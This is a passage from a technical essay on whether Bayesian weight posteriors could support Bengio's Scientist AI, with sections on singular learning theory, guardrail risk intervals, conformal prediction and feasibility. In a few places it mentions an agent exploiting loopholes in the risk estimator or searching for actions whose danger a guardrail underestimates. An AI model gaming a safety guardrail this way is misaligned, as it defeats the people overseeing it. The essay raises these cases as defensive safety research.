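JSP-GFN already includes a posterior over weights in its posterior over explanations, and Scientist AI could do the same. Scientists have no compact theory of some things, such as how a face looks from different angles, and the best they can do is fit a network to the data. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, since one of Scientist AI's theories could specify the parameters of a small predictor for one variable in one kind of context. People could still see which variable it predicts and from which causes, but they couldn't interpret its parameters.

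Bengio and colleagues describe such a theory as a last resort, because it takes so many bits to write down. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each. If every bit halves the prior, the predictor's prior is $2^{8000}$ times smaller than that of a theory with no parameters. If it predicts each observation better by a tenth of a bit, it overtakes that theory only after 80,000 observations.

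The two kinds of posterior are therefore less distinct than the 2025 paper's phrase "not a distribution over neural networks" suggests. Bayesian deep learning could infer these parts of a theory, but it would not infer the rest, which includes the choice of variables and the causal structure that connects them.

### Networks that skip both posteriors

Prior-fitted networks, a form of amortized inference, learn the posterior predictive without representing a distribution over weights or hypotheses. The officer would again simulate outbreaks, drawing each theory from her prior, but she would train the network to predict who will fall ill next instead of which theory is true.

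The usual training loss is lowest when the network outputs her posterior predictive, which is 0.11 for a visitor who eats only at the market. The network then averages correctly over the theories with a single setting of its weights.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, study transformers of this kind, which they call Bayes-filtered transformers. In the ideal case, a network's prediction for the next symbol $y$ after a history $y_{1:n}$ is

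$$\pi_\theta(y \mid y_{1:n}) = \int k(y \mid y_{1:n})\,\Pi(dk \mid y_{1:n}),$$

where $k$ is a latent task, such as a table of symbol frequencies, and $\Pi$ is the posterior over tasks. This holds exactly only with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation.

The hidden posterior can be recovered from the predictions. Baker and colleagues had their transformers generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols without any starting data. The symbol frequencies that each sequence settles into amount to one sample from the prior over tasks, and the researchers checked these samples against the known prior. The officer could instead start from her town's records and have the network generate records for thousands of further visitors who eat only at the market. In about half of these simulated futures, one visitor in five would fall ill, and in the rest, one in fifty. The share of futures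 with the higher rate would be her posterior probability for the market. The method can't separate theories that predict the same future observations, but it does show that you can get a posterior over hypotheses without one over weights.

This approach works only if someone can simulate data from the prior. The officer can do this for four theories about a fever. For Scientist AI, the simulator would have to generate worlds, including what people write in them, from a prior over all causal models. An ordinary language model resembles a prior-fitted network in some ways, because it also learns to predict sequences from many sources. But the sources in its training data are mostly writers, so even an ideal version would infer who is writing and what they will write next.

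### The case from singular learning theory

The best argument that weight posteriors already contain something like a posterior over explanations comes from singular learning theory. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it to describe Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same function. It builds on the fact that some functions have many more such settings than others.

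The theory's main quantity is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve the remaining excess loss. In the town where everyone used both places or neither, the good settings form a strip along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Halving the permitted loss narrows the strip by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which takes half a bit, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the records also included people who used only one place, the good settings would form a small ellipse. Halving the permitted loss would then halve its area, so $\lambda$ would be 1. In general, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters when every direction matters, and lower when some do not. Regions with a low $\lambda$ are called degenerate.

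Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain how $\lambda$ affects the posterior. For two regions $A$ and $B$ with average losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ on $n$ examples, the log odds are approximately

$$\ln \frac{p_n(A)}{p_n(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\ln n.$$

Suppose $A$ has $\lambda = 5$ and $B$ has $\lambda = 8$, and $B$'s loss is lower by 0.001. After 10,000 examples, the posterior favours the more degenerate region $A$ by a factor of about 45 million. The two are equally probable at about 31,000 examples, and after 100,000 the posterior favours the more accurate region $B$ by a factor of more than $10^{28}$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes such a sudden switch as a phase transition. A scientist who kept a simple theory until there was strong enough evidence for a more complicated one would behave in much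 the same way.

The preference also improves predictions. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected error on new data is about $\lambda/n$, so among solutions that fit the truth exactly, the posterior concentrates on those that generalise best. There is evidence that $\lambda$ measures something like the length of a theory. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that, in tests on the Pythia family of language models, estimates of $\lambda$ closely track how far a network can be compressed.

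Bushnaq (2025) takes the argument furthest in *From SLT to AIT*, which compares a weight posterior with Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian learning that averages over all computer programs and favours short ones. Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so he uses a version with limits on program length, time and memory. This version's total loss exceeds that of any program within those limits by at most that program's length in bits.

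Bushnaq proves a similar bound for weights. Take any good setting $w^*$, and suppose that the settings whose log-probabilities match its own to within $\epsilon$ bits on every possible input make up a fraction $2^{-C}$ of the prior. Those settings alone guarantee that the Bayesian average gives the $N$ observed labels a probability of at least

$$2^{-C} \cdot 2^{-N\epsilon} \cdot P(\text{labels} \mid w^*).$$

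Over the whole sequence, the average's log loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most $C + N\epsilon$ bits. So $C$ corresponds to a program's length, and a function that many weight settings express counts as a short program. Unlike the standard theorems of singular learning theory, the bound doesn't assume that new data resemble the old.

A posterior over weights can distinguish between ways of computing the same function. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) place computer programs in a continuous space by letting the machine that runs them make occasional reading errors. For a small program that checks whether a text contains the letter A, they found that only 4 of 30 directions in this space affected the output to second order. Which directions matter depends on how the program works, so two programs with identical predictions can have different values of $\lambda$, and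 the posterior can prefer one to the other.

If all of this carried over to large networks, using weights instead of theories would be a little like changing programming languages. The prior over functions would differ somewhat from Scientist AI's, but a modest amount of data would overcome the difference.

### Where the argument falls short

The argument that a weight posterior matches induction over programs still requires a network to do as well as any program, up to a fixed overhead for translating between the two. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Transformers that reason step by step can simulate a general-purpose computer, but in his attempted proofs, interference from unused weights kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one. If that factor were 2, a theory of 1,000 bits would have a prior of $2^{-2000}$ instead of $2^{-1000}$.

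The bound also limits only the total loss. If $C$ is 1,000 bits, the network can give the truth a probability of one in a million about 50 times. In the town where everyone used both places or neither, the records test only the sum of the weights, so much of this allowance may remain when the first person arrives who eats only at the market. The bound ensures that the network will eventually learn from its mistakes, but it does not rule out a harmful first mistake.

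What counts as simple depends on how the designers parameterise the model. If a network with one weight $u$ gives the market an effect of $3 + u^3$, many small values of $u$ give almost exactly 3. An effect of 3 therefore has $\lambda = 1/6$, while no effect has $\lambda = 1/2$. The lower $\lambda$ makes "the market adds exactly 3 to the score" count as simpler than "the market does nothing". *My criticism of singular learning theory* makes the same objection with a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials. In the discussion, a defender of the theory replied that $\lambda$ measures complexity relative to a particular model, and accepted that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well. The critic agreed that the polynomial example was pathological and that a low $\lambda$ probably goes with simplicity in real networks.

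Scientist AI's prior has a similar weakness, since the length of a theory depends on the language used to write it. But for program length, a theorem limits this dependence, because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. Murfet and Troiani say that no comparable result exists for the geometry they study, and that it is unclear what form such a result could take.

A more direct conflict with Scientist AI arises when two explanations fit the data equally well. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using training data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to be properly nested, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" satisfies the second rule but not the first. Bayes' rule doesn't change the prior odds between two fixed theories that predict the data equally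 well. In a posterior over weights, however, the odds in favor of the solution with the lower $\lambda$ keep growing with $n$. If the values of $\lambda$ differ by 1, then 10,000 examples that fit both rules still produce odds of roughly 10,000 to one.

This result is mathematically correct. Each rule has slightly imperfect versions nearby, and the data eliminate more of them around one rule than around the other. Murphy's system penalises theories with extra fitted parameters for the same reason. But when the competing explanations are plain statements, such as "the food infects people" and "sick people go to the market for remedies", a network's geometry is a poor reason to become almost certain of one of them, and Scientist AI needs to keep both.

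A single degenerate region can also contain rival explanations. The strip along $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ has one value of $\lambda$, yet it contains "well only", "market only" and "both". This happens because training data that cannot distinguish the explanations cannot distinguish the weight settings that express them either.

These results describe the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that practitioners use stochastic gradient descent instead. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent finds the solutions that the posterior favours, which they call a hypothesis, not a theorem. Their experiments offer some support, because changing the training data according to the theory shifted the share of networks that learned each bracket rule. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of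 the Regret Landscape* (2026) still lists the relationship between gradient descent and the posterior as an important open problem. A commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* is more sceptical and argues that gradient descent is typically a completely different learning algorithm because it searches only locally.

Finally, nobody can read a degenerate region as a claim about the world. Its learning coefficient is a single number, and two regions with the same number could express contradictory theories. Researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weight settings close to a trained network and measuring how much the loss rises, so they learn only about the region that training reached. The officer's rule $g$ was easy to write because her network had two weights and she had decided in advance what each one meant. For a language model, researchers would have to discover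 the rule through interpretability work. Wang and Murfet's method recovers some structure. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they identified which training data promote a circuit that continues repeated patterns, and used this to speed up or delay the circuit's formation. But that circuit is a mechanism for predicting words, and researchers are still far from finding "the market is a source of the fever" in the weights of a model thousands of times larger.

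## Could uncertainty over weights do a job inside a Scientist AI?

A posterior over weights may still be useful inside a Scientist AI, even if it can't replace a posterior over explanations. The Predictor's answer is an estimate of the posterior probability, and a guardrail has to account for how wrong that estimate could be. The confidence intervals that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would express this computational uncertainty, but their 2026 paper leaves measuring it to future work. A weight posterior is a natural candidate for measuring it, because networks that fit the training examples equally well can give different answers to a new query.

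Computational uncertainty is different from uncertainty about the world. The health officer's figure of 0.11 for the visitor who eats at the market already includes her doubt about which theory is right. She has no computational uncertainty because she added up all four theories exactly. More arithmetic wouldn't change the figure, though new case records could. With thirty possible sources, her priors and the records still determine one correct figure, but she can't finish the sum and has to rely on a network's estimate. More computation would bring that estimate closer to the correct figure, while more records could change the correct figure itself.

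### A decision at the guardrail

Suppose an AI agent that manages the town's food supply proposes reopening the market for a day. The town allows any action with less than a 1% probability of serious harm, and the Predictor's estimate is 0.8%. A guardrail that uses only the estimate allows the action. But if the estimate has a 95% interval of 0.2% to 3%, the correct probability could be three times the limit. A guardrail that compares the upper end of the interval with the limit blocks the action.

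The guardrail could also postpone the decision and compute for longer. It could then allow the action if the interval narrowed to 0.6–0.9%, but should block it if the interval moved to 1.2–2%. The system would use extra computation only on queries where the interval includes the limit.

Even using the average of the possible values can change the decision. Suppose the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 0.8%, with 95% of them between about 0.2% and 3%. The correct probability then has a 37% chance of being above the limit. The average is 1.02%, which is higher than 0.8% because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it. A guardrail that used this average would block the action too.

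A fixed safety margin would be simpler, and Bengio and colleagues show how one would work in the 2026 paper. If the Predictor's error is never more than $\delta$, any estimate below $1\% - \delta$ guarantees that the posterior probability is below 1%. An estimate of 0.8% therefore passes only if $\delta$ is under 0.2 percentage points. In the example the error could be 2.2 points, and a margin that wide would block every action, because no estimate can be below zero. A margin in odds works better, but it would still block many harmless actions. The odds at 3% are about 3.8 times the odds at 0.8%, so a guardrail that applied this margin to every query would accept only estimates below 0.26%. A useful interval has to be wide on the queries that the Predictor answers badly and narrow on the others.

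### Caution about theories

The cautious bound that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 addresses a different risk, because it ranges over hypotheses, not weights. Suppose the Predictor's 0.8% is exactly right and is the average over two theories. One has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.1%, while the other has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 7.1%. The average is below the limit, and the interval has no width because there is no computational uncertainty. But the cautious rule uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. That is the second theory, which gives 7.1%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

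More computation would not change this result, but more data about which theory is right could. Sampling the Predictor's weights would not reveal the 7.1% either, because every sampled network estimates the same average over theories. The spread of their estimates therefore does not measure how much the theories disagree.

That version of the rule assumes independent observations. Bengio and colleagues proved another bound for data in which earlier results affect later ones. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. For the officer's four theories, each theory's share of that combined posterior is 1 for the well, 0.43 for the market, 0.22 for both and 0.10 for neither. With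 $\alpha = 0.3$, she keeps the well and market theories and estimates the visitor's risk at 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, she keeps only the well theory, and the estimated risk falls to 0.02.

For the bound to always hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$, she must choose $\alpha$ below $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory. If the market theory is true and she accepts a 5% chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and she keeps all four theories. In Scientist AI, where a theory's prior might halve with every bit of its length, a true theory of 100 bits would require an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-31}$. Some extremely improbable theories of disaster would then count toward the bound.

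Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of this caution on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, using 1,024 theories about how each arm's features determine its reward. The machine exploded if a reward was too high. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

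The limit on each action's risk also matters. When the limit was 10%, even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The experiment had few enough theories for exact Bayesian updating. A Scientist AI would have to estimate the cautious bound with a network, so the 7.1% would need its own uncertainty interval. Bengio and colleagues list correcting errors in such estimates as an open problem, partly because an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

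### An interval from the Predictor's weights

Engineers could get an interval from a weight posterior by drawing twenty settings of the Predictor's weights and computing the probability of harm with each. The estimates should be close together where the training examples determine them and further apart elsewhere, so the interval's width would vary from query to query, as a guardrail needs.

The closest test of this idea comes from amortized inference in science. *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn from simulations to infer the parameters behind an observation. When simulations take so much computation that a network can train on only a few, many settings of its weights fit them equally well, and a single network is often overconfident. Delaunoy and colleagues therefore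 averaged over a posterior on the weights. They call the uncertainty this captures computational, because running more simulations would reduce it.

The usual bell-curve prior over weights did not work well. On one benchmark, the average answer was miscalibrated before any training, at every width tried for the curve. The fix was to adjust the weight prior until the average untrained network returned approximately the prior over the parameters. In the fever town, the average untrained network would then give the market its prior probability of 0.35, regardless of the records.

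With the adjusted prior, the averaged answers were well calibrated on the benchmarks with as few as about ten simulations, and on a cosmology problem with a few hundred. This is good evidence that a weight posterior can represent computational uncertainty. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) adds that the method does not strictly guarantee cautious answers.

Scientist AI differs in a way that makes the posterior harder to interpret. In Delaunoy's setting, every simulation comes with the parameters that produced it. The probability that a network gives to those parameters is a likelihood, so Bayes' rule applies to the weights. The 2025 design instead uses a matching loss, such as trajectory balance, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from their targets on generated examples. Engineers can still define a distribution over weights,

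$$p_\lambda(w) \propto p(w)\,e^{-\lambda L(w)},$$

where $L(w)$ is the matching loss, but no observation determines the correct value of $\lambda$.

The choice of $\lambda$ can decide whether the guardrail allows an action. In the simplest case, the spread of the networks' answers on a logarithmic scale is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so making $\lambda$ 64 times larger narrows the interval from 0.2%–3% to about 0.67%–0.94%. The guardrail then allows the market to reopen, even though nobody has collected new evidence or improved the estimate. Adjustments of this size are realistic, since the hand-set values in the IVON-LoRA experiments made each training example count at least 50 times.

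Generating more examples also narrows the distribution, but it cannot make up for a missing theory. If no example treats the market as a source, twenty networks might all give estimates between 0.7% and 0.9% when the correct probability is 5%. A guardrail that would otherwise have kept a wide margin might then allow the action because the interval is narrow.

Approximating the weight posterior adds another error. Wide intervals matter most on unfamiliar queries, such as those about people who used only the well or only the market, but a diagonal Gaussian can make the intervals for these queries far too narrow.

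### Ensembles and conformal prediction

Engineers could instead train several Predictors from different random starts and use the range of their answers. This avoids choosing $\lambda$, and ensembles came closer than a diagonal Gaussian to the reference posterior in the small-network comparison described earlier. Delaunoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles also improved the calibration of inference networks. But ten Predictors take about ten times as much compute to train as one, and if they all learn from the same generated examples, they can all miss the same theory. Giving each Predictor its own Explainer would make this less likely.

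Conformal prediction measures a network's errors on held-out cases and widens its answers accordingly, without needing a distribution over weights. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited a textbook on this method as the reference for their proposed intervals. Suppose engineers have 999 test queries whose correct posterior probabilities they know from very long computations. For each query, they divide the correct odds by the Predictor's odds, then sort the ratios. If the 950th smallest ratio is 3.8, they multiply the odds of every new estimate by 3.8, which turns an estimate of 0.8% into about 3%. The resulting upper limit is at or above the correct probability for at least 95% of new queries on average, provided they resemble the test queries.

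This guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, but its conditions are hard for a guardrail to meet. Engineers can compute the correct answer only for fairly small problems, so the test queries may be easier than the real ones. The failures could also be concentrated among the most dangerous requests, because the 95% is an average. An agent that searches for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates would break the assumption that new queries resemble the test queries.

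A weight posterior could still improve the conformal method. If engineers divide each held-out error by the spread among sampled networks, they can give wider intervals to queries on which the networks disagree. The held-out errors set the overall width, so a badly chosen $\lambda$ does much less damage. The posterior then only has to rank queries by difficulty, which is more realistic than using it to set the interval directly.

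The 2026 design also offers a way to express this doubt without a weight posterior. A statement such as "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is a mathematical claim, and the data and the prior determine whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Predictor can therefore assign it a probability, as it can for any other statement. In the example, a well-trained Predictor would give it 0.63. But this answer comes from the same network as the 0.8%, so the two could be wrong together. Bengio and colleagues also propose an explicit estimator of the Predictor's error in judging risk, so that the guardrail could adjust its threshold.

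### Harm classifiers for the short-term guardrail

Bayesian LoRA fits best in the short-term plan, which starts from an existing language model. A guardrail built this way may have to learn from a small set of labelled examples of harmful requests. Its main uncertainty would then come from having too few labels, which a posterior over weights represents well. Bayesian adapters also had their clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when training data were scarce.

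A 2024 paper from the Laplace-LoRA team applied the method to reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would like them. A system that generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick responses that the reward model overrates. In the paper's experiments, taking the reward model's uncertainty into account reduced this problem. A guardrail has a similar problem when an agent can keep proposing actions until one passes, so this result is more relevant to safety than accuracy on multiple-choice questions is.

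Related work on GFlowNets treats the reward itself as uncertain. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) uses a simple polynomial to approximate how a sampler's choices would change under different rewards. One proposed use is to draw several possible rewards at each step and take the action the sampler would choose under most of them. The paper suggests language models as a natural next application, because the models that score their reasoning learn from limited data about human preferences. It uses a search for mathematical formulas as a stand-in for that application.

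A Bayesian harm classifier would still be far less precise than a 1% limit requires. In the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, the lowest average calibration error was 5.4 percentage points, while the decision about the market depended on a difference of 0.2 points. The two figures measure different things, since the calibration tests measured confidence in a chosen answer, not the probability of rare harms. But if a classifier has passed only such tests, there is little reason to trust it to distinguish 0.8% from 1%.

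Disagreement among the sampled adapters is more useful as a signal that a request needs human review. If some adapters classify a request as harmless and others as dangerous, the guardrail can block it and send it to a person, whose judgement becomes a new training label. This use does not require exact probabilities. Agreement among the adapters should not count as proof of safety, because they all share the same frozen language model.

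Bengio opposes relying in the longer term on labelled examples of harm, because a system could easily overfit them. He would instead describe the kind of harm in words and have the system consider every plausible interpretation of that description, given what people have written. Uncertainty about what "harm" means would then belong in the posterior over hypotheses, and a Bayesian adapter trained on labels would be a temporary measure.

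### Exploration and auditing in the long-term design

In the long-term design, weight uncertainty could help a sampler find theories it has missed. *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) adapts Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The player draws one possible set of payouts from the posterior and plays as if it were correct. The GFlowNet version gives the network several final layers, called heads, each with its own policy. To build each object, it picks a head at random and follows that head's policy to the end. Each head trains on a random selection of the resulting trajectories, so the heads tend to disagree mainly on unfamiliar objects.

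The network can take a series of unusual steps if it follows one head throughout. If it only takes occasional random steps, the ordinary policy usually leads it straight back to familiar objects. In a test with sequences of 120 zeros and ones, the method found 60% more modes than ordinary training or two kinds of random exploration, and needed only about 15% more computing time.

A later comparison, *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025), was less favourable. It tested a simplified version of the method on grids with four high-reward regions. Even on a grid of 64 squares, this version struggled to find all four with 16,000 trajectories. The paper's own method adds a small network whose output varies with a random input, and uses this variation to represent what the sampler has not yet learned. The enhanced version of that method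 found all four regions on this grid and on one with 256 squares. These problems are tiny compared with a search through scientific theories.

Other exploration methods don't use a posterior over weights. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) discusses training another GFlowNet to look for novel objects. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) trains samplers in sequence, directing each new one towards the modes that earlier ones cover poorly. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) notes that earlier work on GFlowNet exploration is empirical, and gives a theory of posterior-sampling strategies for when the reward must be learned. It is too early to say which approach would work best at Scientist AI's scale.

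Exploration is the safest use of weight uncertainty in the long-term design. If a poor weight posterior makes the heads disagree about the wrong theories, training wastes time on them, but the sampler's target posterior stays the same. Using weight uncertainty to set intervals is riskier, because an interval that is too narrow can let a harmful action through. Exploration also follows the rule against learning from the effects of deployed answers, because the sampler tries out theories inside the computer, not actions in the world.

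The 2026 paper suggests one more use, in testing its safety argument, which assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with a similar loss. Bengio and colleagues mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics as a possible way to look for them. This method adds noise to gradient descent so that it moves among different settings of the weights. Researchers could check whether the Predictors it finds underestimate harm in a coordinated way. If many did, the assumption would be false, but a search that found none could have missed them.

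## How strongly does progress on weight posteriors support the feasibility of Scientist AI?

An observation supports a claim if it was more probable with the claim true than with the claim false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the support is. With $F$ for "Scientist AI is feasible" and $E$ for the progress on weight posteriors,

$$\frac{p(F \mid E)}{p(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{p(F)}{p(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{p(E \mid F)}{p(E \mid \text{not } F)}.$$

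This is Bayes' rule written in odds. "Feasible" here means that someone can build a Predictor accurate enough to serve as a guardrail, at a cost someone will pay. The progress consists mainly of variational optimizers that train language models at close to the usual cost, and Bayesian adapters for models with up to 30 billion parameters.

Suppose someone assigned a probability of 0.30 to Scientist AI being feasible before learning about the progress on weight posteriors. The table shows three ways to interpret that progress, using illustrative numbers.

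| Reading | Probability of the progress if Scientist AI is feasible | Probability of the progress if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability of feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Weak evidence | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| No evidence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 |

The readings agree that the progress was likely if Scientist AI can work. They disagree about how likely it was if Scientist AI cannot.

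Nobody appears to have argued for any of these readings in print, so the analysis below is original. Advocates of Bayesian deep learning have not discussed Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues mentioned weight posteriors in 2025 only to contrast them with their own proposal.

### Four claims that all have to be true

Scientist AI is feasible only if four claims hold:

- Cost: a network can learn to approximate a Bayesian posterior at scale without costing far more than ordinary training.
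- Search: the system finds the explanations that hold most of the probability.
- Scoring: the system can judge priors and likelihoods well enough to aim at the right posterior.
- Competition: the finished system keeps up with ordinary models, so that people use it and it understands the agents it has to check.

Progress on weight posteriors is mainly evidence about how much compute the inference needs. How much it should raise the probability that all four claims are true depends on how doubtful the claim about compute was beforehand.

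Suppose two pessimists both start with a probability of 0.30 that Scientist AI is feasible. The first gives the cost claim a probability of 0.4 but thinks the other claims would probably hold if it did. The second gives the cost claim a probability of 0.9 but doubts that anyone can solve search and scoring. Both think the recent progress had a probability of 0.8 if the cost claim is true and 0.1 if it is false.

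| | Pessimist about cost | Pessimist about search and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cost claim, before the progress | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Search, scoring and competition, if the cost claim holds | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Feasibility, before | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cost claim, after the progress | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Feasibility, after | 0.63 | 0.33 |

These results match the strong and weak readings exactly. The pessimist about cost thinks most failures of Scientist AI would have causes that also prevented the progress, so the probability of the progress given failure is (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.1) / 0.70 = 0.2. The other pessimist thinks most failures would have nothing to do with cost, so the same calculation gives (0.60 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.1) / 0.70 = 0.7.

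Progress in training weight posteriors efficiently is no evidence that a posterior over explanations can be trained efficiently if that progress was equally likely whether or not it can.

News about computing requirements alone can never raise the probability above one in three for the pessimist about search and scoring. Ten papers on variational training aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because once one variational optimizer works on language models, its successors will probably work too, whether or not anyone can search for explanations. If she treated the papers as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, she would mistakenly reach 0.62.

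### The case for strong evidence

Many researchers doubted that Bayesian inference over network weights was computationally practical. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis, states flatly that maximum likelihood scales to big networks and datasets but Bayesian inference does not. Even Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), who argued for Bayesian deep learning on behalf of 25 researchers in *Position*, called scalability the major impediment. Among the field's most important unsolved problems, they included showing that the methods work with little computation.

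Two years later, one of the 25 co-wrote a much more confident paper, which shares the short title *Position*. In it, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that the doubt is out of date even for sampling methods, which used to be the slowest. They report that once ordinary training has found a good starting point, drawing samples takes about as long as that training did. Older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long.

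Scientist AI also has to approximate a posterior, so it would be hopeless if Bayesian methods could never work at scale. That general objection now looks wrong. Much of the trouble with early variational methods came from the optimizer, though researchers blamed the objective. Perhaps hypothesis samplers look limited today for similarly mundane reasons.

One reply is that some of the doubt remains. Sommer and Rügamer say that "only crude approximations are feasible" for networks with billions of parameters, and they advise researchers to work with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions instead. Using the samples also takes a lot of computation, since each one is a whole network that has to process every question. In their comparison of recent methods, prediction could take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single ordinary network. They add that the benefits for open-ended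 text generation are still unclear.

A more serious problem is that some of the original doubt never applied to explanations. According to the thesis, nobody can design an informative prior over weights because nobody can interpret the effect of an individual weight. The health officer, by contrast, understood what each theory meant, so she could base her priors on earlier outbreaks.

The strongest reply is Bengio's own case for feasibility. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said that Scientist AI would use the same network architectures and gradient descent as current models, and that only the objective and the data preparation would change. He called the objective fairly close to maximum likelihood, which already works well in pretraining, and did not expect the cost to differ much.

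If Bengio is right, the claim about compute was already probable before any variational optimizer worked, so the optimizers' success adds little support. He could be wrong, for instance because each training step needs many samples from the Explainer, but then an efficient way to fit a bell curve around each weight wouldn't help, because the extra compute would be going to a different part of the computation. The progress strongly supports feasibility only for someone who thought that all approximate Bayesian learning would fail at scale for some shared reason.

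These replies don't refute the broader lesson about mistaken pessimism, but a single reversal is weak evidence for it, because many methods that looked unpromising at scale did turn out to work poorly there.

### The case for weak evidence

The methods that have scaled to the largest models mostly don't search for different solutions. Papamarkou and colleagues describe Laplace and variational approximations as "fundamentally local", because each captures a single mode. Scientist AI needs that search, because a missing mode is the error that Bengio fears most.

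Sommer and Rügamer, who work in the field, identify the same gap. They argue that the main bottleneck for sampling weights is the lack of scalable ways to explore, rather than the sampler. On this view, the progress shows that local inference can take little compute, but it is not evidence for or against the claim about search.

A defender of Bayesian deep learning could object that sampling methods now cover several modes. Sommer and Rügamer collect results for networks with 11 to 73 million weights in which sampling matched or beat strong baselines, including deep ensembles. In another experiment, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 model. The score for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.80 to 0.95, although the loss on English text got slightly worse.

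However, the way these methods cover several modes may not work for theories. Engineers train a number of networks from different random starts, then run a sampler from each one to explore nearby networks. This works because gradient descent leads from almost any random start to some network that fits the data. But with theories about a fever, no series of small adjustments leads from "the well is a source" to "mosquitoes spread it", with each step fitting the records a little better than the last. A hypothesis sampler would have to propose mosquitoes outright, and restarting it at random doesn't guarantee that it will.

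The evidence is somewhat stronger for LawZero's short-term guardrail, which could use a Bayesian adapter directly. If feasibility meant only a useful guardrail of this sort, 0.8 and 0.5 might be reasonable choices for the two probabilities, and they would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.41. A higher estimate is hard to justify, because temperature scaling, which involves no posterior, did about as well as Bayesian adapters in several tests.

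### The case for no evidence

Someone could go further and say that the two projects share only a vocabulary. Their posteriors are over different things, and their algorithms differ too. IVON relies on the curvature of a loss, which true-or-false statements don't have. The obstacles are also different, since work on weight posteriors has mostly been limited by compute, while Scientist AI's hardest problems are search and scoring.

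Papamarkou and colleagues unintentionally support this reading. One newer direction they list for the field is to treat language models as distributions inside larger programs, and they ask how one could average over latent variables that a language model generates. The Predictor and Explainer together have to do something close to this. Papamarkou and colleagues leave the question open and don't suggest that posteriors over weights would answer it.

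The three differences are real but only partial. JSP-GFN's posterior over explanations includes a posterior over the weights of small networks. On-policy GFlowNets have the same average gradient as variational methods, so advice about noisy gradients or step sizes might transfer between them. Weight uncertainty could also help a sampler explore, or help a guardrail detect that its own estimate is unreliable.

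These connections justify a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, because they concern components that Scientist AI could replace. Even if nobody had ever trained a language model with a variational optimizer, engineers could still use an ensemble to find unreliable estimates, and LawZero could still train a Predictor with ordinary gradient descent.

### Could local success count against feasibility?

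After more than thirty years of work on Bayesian neural networks, the methods that scale furthest still describe only one mode of the posterior. This may count against the feasibility of Scientist AI, because if efficient search over very different solutions were possible, we might expect this field to have found some of it by now, since it would have been useful there. The evidence would then be "success, but only with local methods". Someone who started with a probability of 0.30 that Scientist AI is feasible, and who gave that evidence a probability of 0.7 if it is feasible and 0.8 if it isn't, would lower their estimate to 0.27.

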